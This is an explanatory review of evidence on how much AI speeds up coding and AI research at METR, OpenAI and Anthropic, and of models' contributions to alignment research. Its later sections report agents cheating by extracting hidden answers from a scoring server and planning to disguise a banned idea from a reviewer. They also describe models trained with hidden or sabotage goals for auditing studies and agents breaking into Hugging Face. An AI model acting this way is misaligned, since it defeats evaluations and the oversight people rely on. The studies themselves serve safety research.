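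METR doesn't trust these numbers as a measure of current speed-ups, mainly because the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it harder to keep people who disliked working without AI.

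Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once, or did something unrelated while an agent worked, and then struggled to report how long a task had taken. Errors in these times could bias the result in either direction, but losing the tasks most promising for AI should make it look less useful than it was. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, but says the trial is only very weak evidence of how much larger.

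An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speed-ups from 5% to 25% depending on the task and developer, compared with METR's overall estimate of about 6%. Its author deliberately favoured high values to explore how much selection might matter, so the 25% figure is not a best guess.

Paying more might bring some of these people back, and METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments. But the problem gets worse as AI tools improve, because a randomized trial needs people willing to work without the tools.

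### More code, somewhat more software

Field studies avoid that problem by observing people who choose their own tools, but researchers must then rule out other explanations for any change. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked engineers to double their output within a year, as measured by merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer proposes and the project accepts.

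Developers proposed an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Output rose about 12% when people started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more. Two other statistical methods gave average effects of adoption of 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues argue, plausibly, that those methods understate an effect that grows with use, but the differing estimates leave the size of the gain quite uncertain.

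Developers don't appear to have simply gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, but this crude measure could miss slow damage to the code. The company had placed no limits on AI spending and had many new projects, and He and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound for the industry.

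In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised commits (small saved sets of changes to a program) by about 180%. It raised the number of projects developers worked on by 50% and releases of finished versions by 30%.

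The 180% is an average of individual percentages, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100% gain. Percentage gains were much larger among the least active developers, so total coding rose by less than 180%. The figure for releases is also limited, because it covers only developers who had released something shortly before adopting the tools.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. MIT Sloan reports that downloads and user reviews didn't rise either. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

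The fall from 180% to 30% suggests that human work further down the line has become the constraint. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort at each stage, which means that more of one does little to replace the other. A simplified stage with equal weights on code and human review shows how strong that is:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

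If the amounts of code and review both start at 1, doubling the code alone raises output by about 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because someone still has to review the code.

### Slower in 2025, faster in 2026

The simplest explanation for the change is that the models improved. The slowdown was found with models whose time horizon was at most about an hour, on tasks that took the developers about two hours. The gap was wider still, because METR's task lengths mostly reflect people who are new to the code. On a small set of METR's own software problems, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers, and that the models' results matched the contractors' times. If that ratio holds elsewhere, an hour-long horizon corresponds to only 3 to 12 minutes of work by someone who knows the code. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would correspond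 to roughly 18 to 64 minutes, and a 16-hour horizon to about one to three hours.

By this rough conversion, the tools used in the 2025 trial would fail at most of the jobs developers gave them. By spring 2026, the best models could do a fair number of such jobs. The GitHub data are consistent with this improvement. Among early adopters of Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), the gain in commits rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out.

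Practice may also be part of the explanation. In the company data studied by He and colleagues, output nearly doubled, but only after about nine months of use, whereas many developers in METR's first trial were new to Cursor. However, Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with the tool, and in the company data the effect of practice is hard to separate from that of better models.

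The benefit of AI also depends on the kind of code. At He and colleagues' company, adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the true effect there could be zero. Maintainers of a huge old project could therefore still gain very little in 2026 while a team on a new one gains a lot.

Together these studies make it likely that by early 2026 AI tools helped many regular users write substantially more code, and helped somewhat with finishing software. There is much less evidence that the tools sped up research. None of the field studies counted discoveries, and a machine-learning team also has to choose experiments, wait for computing time and interpret the results. If any of those is the bottleneck, the team's research will speed up by much less than its coding.

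## How much of their own research AI does at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of the most detailed figures on how much research AI now does, and these figures cover their own work on building AI. The companies do the measuring themselves, choosing what to count and using AI models for some of the grading. METR carried out the main outside check, an 11-week review of Anthropic in autumn 2026, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

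### OpenAI's research intern

In *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set a year earlier. It defines this as an AI system that does clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements, and the longest tasks it discussed in detail would take a person four to eight hours.

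OpenAI counts eight hours of an agent's running time as an agent-workday. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The ratio doesn't measure how much useful work the agents did. An agent that goes in circles for eight hours counts as much as one that solves the problem, and four agents trying the same fix count four times. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

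Agent use kept growing, as OpenAI showed in a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) on November 18:

| Measure | Mid-August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher's daily use, at the prices customers pay | over $600 | about $2,400 |
| Daily use at the 90th percentile | over $7,000 | about $23,000 |
| Agent-workdays | 3.1 per human workday | 5.7 per researcher per calendar day |

The last row mixes two units. If researchers work five days in seven, 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day is about eight per human workday, so running time grew by more than the table shows. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers had run at least four agents at once and over a tenth had run at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. The dollar figures can also mislead, because spending at list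 prices rises when staff switch to a more expensive model, even if they get no more work done.

Active experimenters at OpenAI also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. The number rose as use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, spread, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly over the period, which could by itself let researchers run more experiments. OpenAI didn't separate the two effects, so it's unclear from the count how much the agents contributed.

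OpenAI sorted its agents' output to see what researchers delegate, using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scheme divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny share. OpenAI measured these shares in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. A decision about what to research next may take very few tokens, so the small share is weak evidence of how much planning agents did. OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities is better evidence.

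The most convincing, though modest, sign of saved time in the September report is that researchers asked colleagues for less technical help. They posted fewer requests on a main internal support channel, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the traffic. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them and worked on other improvements instead. Presumably nobody was trying to make these numbers look good, and they show people spending less time on troubleshooting that used to hold up research.

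### Success on researchers' own tasks

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Between January and July, success rates generally rose across tasks of different lengths. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. This may or may not have raised the measured success rate, but it probably over-represents work like fixing a bug, where success is easy to recognise, relative to work like designing an experiment.

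The November figures are for tasks completed without human intervention, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI also gave rates for different kinds of work, some of them broad categories and others specific tasks:

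| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models for users | 25% |

A system that succeeds 79% of the time at watching training runs but only 25% of the time at writing serving code is very useful to some researchers and of little use to others. An average success rate over all tasks would mostly reflect which tasks people chose to delegate.

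OpenAI acknowledges that this choice also changes over time. If researchers learn which tasks agents are bad at and stop assigning them, success rates rise without the model improving. If researchers give a better model harder tasks, the rates understate its improvement. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this problem, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

Naam argues from these data that the best-known forecasts of AI progress are badly wrong. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates derived from METR's benchmark are 33 times his figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google.

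METR's human times mostly come from people new to the code, who can be 5 to 18 times slower than regular maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long the company's own researchers would take, this explains much of the 33-fold difference. A factor of roughly two to seven remains, and Naam is probably right that it reflects the messiness of real work.

He also argues that the 80% figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. This conclusion seems to depend heavily on the choice of 80%. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two length groups, treated as tasks of three and six hours, gives estimates of the task length at which agents succeed half the time. That length rises from about 54 minutes in March to about 2 hours 20 minutes in October, doubling every five months, while the length for 80% success rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. These estimates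 are very rough because each curve has only two data points, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. But the pattern fits the complaints about reliability in OpenAI's report, and it suggests that agents became much more likely to finish a long task while still failing at a fair number of short ones.

Which of these lengths matters depends on how much effort it takes to check the work. Agents with a 50% success rate can be very useful to a researcher who can run four overnight and tell at a glance which one succeeded. If finding a mistake takes as long as doing the work, even an 80% success rate may not be enough.

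### What OpenAI's researchers say

OpenAI also asked its staff where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, specialists in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with all of them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models.

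These are a few people's recollections, and credit for an idea that comes from a conversation is hard to divide even between humans. The difference between two models released about ten weeks apart is still interesting. Staff also complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that they had to check closely before scaling it up, though one staff member had no confidence that people would stay ahead on ideas for long.

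In one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model over a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. OpenAI also asked 101 staff what they would give up for three months to keep their frontier coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power.

The second poll is more informative than most staff surveys because it had people say how much they would give up to keep their AI agents. If a team would accept losing 40% of its people, then 60% of the team with agents is worth about as much as the whole team without them, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). The true figure could be lower, since a team that loses 40% of its people may lose less than 40% of its output, especially if it can choose who goes. The trade was also hypothetical. People would give up a smaller share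 of their computing power, which suggests that researchers feel the shortage of chips more than the shortage of colleagues.

### Anthropic's code and the training-code test

*When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure, Anthropic's best-known, is the share of lines in production code that the company can attribute to Claude. It may be slightly too low, because the attribution has gaps and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines.

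The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, since counting lines ignores quality. An analysis by Kwa, which some of his METR colleagues dispute, helps interpret the figure. Suppose coding takes half of an engineer's time, and every finished project needs the same ratio of code to other work as before. Even instant coding could then only double the amount of code, because the other work would fill all of the engineer's time. An eightfold increase therefore means engineers now produce much more code for each hour of other work.

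Some of that extra code is useful. In April 2026 Claude delivered over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent four years on it, so the estimate reflects how much labor the fixes would have required, not how valuable they were. As AI makes code easier to produce, people will reasonably use it for things that matter less, and the average line will be worth less.

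One of Anthropic's examples shows how an engineer and Claude divided a task. A routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. The engineer gave Claude a little text about the incident and access to the computing cluster, but did not suggest a method. Claude tested one setting at a time on the running jobs, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crash, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally take two to three days. Anthropic chose the example, so it may not be typical, and the task had a clear end point, which was to stop the crashes.

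Anthropic also publishes overall success rates for Claude Code. On the most open-ended tasks, the rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This can't be compared with OpenAI's 35% on long tasks, because Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are, not by how long they take, and uses a Claude model to judge its sessions. The model counts a session as a success when the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections.

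The training-code test is a fairer comparison between models because Anthropic repeats it with every release. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

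Mythos Preview is clearly much better than Opus 4 at this task and achieves far more than a person does in a working day. But the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting program was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Anthropic also gave no figure for what a person could achieve in a month, so the 52-fold speed-up can't be converted into human working time.

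It is harder to test how well models choose what to try next. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the model's proposal with the human's. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's proposal better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. In a second set of 127 moments, where the human's choice had been strong, it rated the models' proposals better only about 20% of the time.

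The second set matters as much as the first. If the rates are 64% for wrong turns and 20% for other moments, the model would match the researcher overall only if about two-thirds of all moments were wrong turns, which is surely too many for competent researchers. The improvement from one model to the next is evidence of better judgement, but the models were still worse than Anthropic's staff at choosing the next step in ordinary research.

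Staff guesses are much higher than this evidence suggests. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, citing METR's finding that developers overestimate such gains. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports. By autumn, users of the best internal model reported a 12-fold gain, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and the people who answer such polls may be the keenest users.

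### The index on which Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic released a prototype R&D Automation Index, one of the measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels that matter most:

- **AL0:** no AI is involved.
- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI may do large parts of a task, under close human direction.
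- **AL4, "leads":** AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI identifies a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution and deploys it, with no human involved.

Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, so about two-thirds was at AL3. No measured area had reached AL5.

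Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal work records, and used its own models to make the ratings. The company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A model may give AI too much credit when rating who led a task. Written records also miss work that nobody writes down, such as an engineer thinking about a problem on the way home.

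The jump from under 1% to 26% is also partly a product of the scale. If a typical task needed three rounds of human direction in February, which the raters counted as AL3, and one in August, which they counted as AL4, then a moderate improvement would have moved many tasks from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time. The index also doesn't weight tasks by how much they contribute to a better model. Claude could have led a quarter of the work with little influence on the most important choices, or it could have removed the worst delays, and the index would be the same.

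### Why faster work is not equally faster progress

Most of these figures measure inputs or activity, such as agent hours, lines of code and numbers of experiments. Progress is slower because some of the work hasn't sped up. Engineers call the rule Amdahl's law. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 60% of the work in a ten-day project ten times faster, six days of work shrink to 0.6, the other four stay the same, and the project takes 4.6 days. That is about 2.2 times faster overall, although anyone looking only at the automated part would report a tenfold gain. Making the same part ten times faster again would reduce the total to 4.06 days, a speed-up of less than 2.5 times. Doubling the speed of the other four days of work instead would reduce it to 2.6 days, about 3.8 times faster than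 at the start.

The rule is weaker evidence for slow progress than it may seem, because the overall speedup grows as AI takes over more of the work. If AI does 90% of the work at the same tenfold speed, research as a whole becomes about 5.3 times faster. Progress therefore depends heavily on how quickly the unautomated part shrinks, which measures like the automation index are at least meant to track. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which models can increasingly do. On this view, even models that never develop good research taste would let each person steer far more work.

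Both companies have already run into bottlenecks. At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew, and staff produce more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. OpenAI warns that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort, and that computing power may matter more as other limits disappear.

In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra models for security reasons, after its agents broke into Hugging Face and the models showed early signs of dangerous cyber capabilities. In the following week the computing power used for Astra-class reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Researchers evidently had other uses for the chips, as one would expect if computing power was already holding them back. More agents can make better use of a fixed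 number of chips, but those chips still can't run every experiment that people and agents think of.

OpenAI's measure of output has also risen much less than its inputs. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. On OpenAI's internal version, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. That is 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch gives for the frontier since late 2024, while agents' running time per researcher rose elevenfold between May and October. The comparison is a little unfair, because the index covers months before most of that growth, and a model takes time to build. If agents are speeding up research a lot, the rate should rise noticeably over the next year.

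### Did AI or money speed up Anthropic?

METR looked for that kind of acceleration at Anthropic between August and October. It reviewed internal benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the rate of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

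The doubling is less certain than that interval suggests, because the interval doesn't account for choices about which data to include and how to analyse them. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also lists reasons why Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later improvement look larger.

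Faster growth in spending and other inputs is a rival explanation for the acceleration. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that this growth appears to explain much of it, though they leave open how much came from AI. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with the frontier, which is easier than advancing it.

METR is confident that training compute did not grow fast enough to explain the change. This only partly answers the objection, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and computing power for experiments. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi replies that the sceptics look only at released models. From those alone, one can argue that progress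 jumped with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument is hard to defend once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, but outsiders can't test those models.

Even METR's estimate implies a much smaller effect than staff report. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's added contribution it would have risen to 1.2 times the old pace, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. Staff who say they are 12 times as productive may be right about some of their tasks. They may also be overestimating, as the developers METR studied in 2025 did, but bottlenecks alone could explain a good part of the difference.

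Outsiders can't properly check METR's attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check but argues that the redacted details could help other developers go faster. He agrees with METR that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

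## What models have contributed to alignment and interpretability research

Alignment research aims to make AI models pursue what people intend. Interpretability research aims to explain how models work internally, partly so that people can check a model without trusting what it writes. Both fields are short of researchers, and AI companies hope that models can do much of the work. By mid-2026, models could beat experienced researchers' untested ideas on some alignment problems where results could be scored automatically. Models also did all the engineering on two research questions that had no automatic score, but experts rejected the papers they produced.

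### From neurons to circuits

Neural networks are made up of simple units called neurons, which respond more strongly to some inputs than to others. For OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of what each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, responds to. An explanation might be "references to films and their characters". GPT-4 then used the explanation to simulate the neuron's responses, and the explanation's score measured how closely the simulation matched the real ones, according to The Decoder.

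Of the 307,200 neurons, over 1,000, or roughly one in 300, got an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Humans wrote better explanations, but explaining every neuron by hand was impractical. Even a high score showed only that a neuron's activity correlated with some kind of text, not what caused the activity or how it affected the model's output. OpenAI already wanted to automate alignment research itself, and it expected the explanations to improve as models did.

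The clearest benefit is still the amount of work models can do. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a similar system for sparse autoencoders, which turn a network's activity into a larger set of features that may be easier to understand. There can be millions of these features, far too many for people to interpret one by one.

Explaining how the parts work together is harder. A circuit is a set of components that jointly perform a task, such as working out that "Mary" should follow "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits that people had already explained. For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and revised its ideas, using its tools about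 14 times on average. Its descriptions matched the published ones well enough to seem competitive with the experts.

Haklay and colleagues then found good reasons to distrust this result. Opus 4.1 seemed to have memorised the published findings on at least one circuit, and it could guess others from superficial clues. A simpler system, which gave the model a fixed batch of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one go, did about as well as the agent, so letting the agent design its own experiments made little measurable difference. The human answers had problems too, which meant an agent could lose marks for a correct answer. Researchers had labelled one component as attending to the previous word, but in a wider sample the previous word got the most attention only 42% of the time.

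*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that interpretability researchers increasingly use software to find circuits automatically, but still largely rely on human analysis to explain them.

### Finding flaws that researchers planted

An alignment audit is a search for unwanted goals or behaviour in a model. An auditor's skill is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of what is wrong with a real model. Anthropic therefore trained a model with a known flaw to see whether an auditor would find it. Anthropic taught the model about errors in reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of those errors. The model learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things it had never been rewarded for, and further training taught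 it to hide this goal.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic gave an AI agent the task of finding a model's hidden goal, which four human teams had already attempted. The agent could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, a single agent found the goal 13% of the time, and it often stuck with an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so the rate could rise this much without any single agent becoming a better auditor. The right finding would still have to be picked out from the wrong ones.

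Anthropic built two other agents. The first wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had specified, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. It failed mostly on subtle or rare behaviours, where a person would most want help. The second held hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many merely suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

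Anthropic adopted several of the second agent's tests, and the third agent found behaviours that Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude 4. The agents' success rates are less certain than their practical use, because Anthropic tested the first agent on the same game it had used to develop it, and planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise by accident.

In March 2026 Anthropic released AuditBench, a broader test made up of 56 models with hidden behaviours. An agent's success at finding a behaviour varied a lot with how the researchers had planted it. Agents did best with tools that use only a model's inputs and outputs, although tools that look inside the model sometimes helped. This is slightly disappointing for interpretability, which had been important in winning the 2025 game.

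In a test Anthropic ran two months earlier, a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to be saboteurs and cleared both harmless ones. But the saboteurs were not subtle, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise models more capable than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model teach a stronger one. The weak teacher labels examples, often wrongly, and the strong student trains on those labels. A good method gets the student to perform well despite its teacher's mistakes.

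Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured this as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 65% has a PGR of 0.25.

The task was to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23. Then nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem for five days, sharing results and code, and reached 0.97. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

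In the example above, that would be the difference between a student at 64.6% and one at 79.4%, which is a very large improvement. But the human comparison is weak, because the two researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more working time. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test. A fairer human baseline would surely have been higher, though it's hard to say by how much.

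Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents did better when each was given a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about triple the human score. A fixed workflow also made them perform worse, because it stopped them from trying a small experiment before committing to a large one.

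The best method also worked on new kinds of data, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding, because it relied on the student's initial judgments already being reasonably good.

Next, the researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly by checking it against the student's own opinion, and then trains the student on the corrected labels. It raised the score by half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of asking for the student's opinion, and they suspect it gave them too little information. Anthropic describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but the full write-up lists the method as one of the best, with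 a PGR of 0.78. The method that reached 0.97 apparently never had a production test, so the failure is weaker evidence against the agents than Anthropic's description suggests.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but when they patched the setup, the agents found new ways to cheat.

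### Ten failures and 28 researchers

The next study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave the agents problems closer to everyday safety training. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests already measure, including deception, jailbreaks, hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a better way of training a small open model. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

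Each failure had three to five tests. A new method's score on each test was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two tests and none on a third has an arithmetic mean of 40% but a geometric mean of zero. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

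The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. These methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every comparison. The agents weren't optimising for any of these checks, so the results are better evidence than a high score on the original tests.

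For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and they took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Even if all five agents ran for that long, their model use would cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

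Neither Chen and colleagues nor Anthropic treats this as a direct comparison, mainly because the humans could not test and improve their ideas. This put the humans at a large disadvantage, because one unlucky test out of four is enough for a zero under this scoring rule. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. The agents kept the best of roughly 150 attempts. If each score had a random error of two points, the best of 150 equally good methods would on average look about five points better than it was.

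The headline figures for deception are also easy to misread. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is the average of six people's proposals. The agents' best method was 20% better than the best human one, which implies that one person closed about two-thirds of the gap without running any experiments. If that person had two days to run experiments on a computer, I would not expect the agents to win by much, if at all.

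That is a guess, since nobody ran the experiment.

Most of what the agents proposed was already in the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own better answers, a published technique, and on power seeking, 95% used one standard family of methods. The agents' advantage was in trying many versions and keeping what worked. The AI judge that rated novelty found the human ideas no more original. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty that didn't, although the agents in all sixty runs had read the same papers first.

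Cheating was rarer than in the earlier study. A monitoring model flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the flagged attempts resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. The monitor relied partly on agents writing down their intentions, as one did when it planned how to disguise a banned idea from its reviewer. Future models may not do this, which would make cheating harder to detect.

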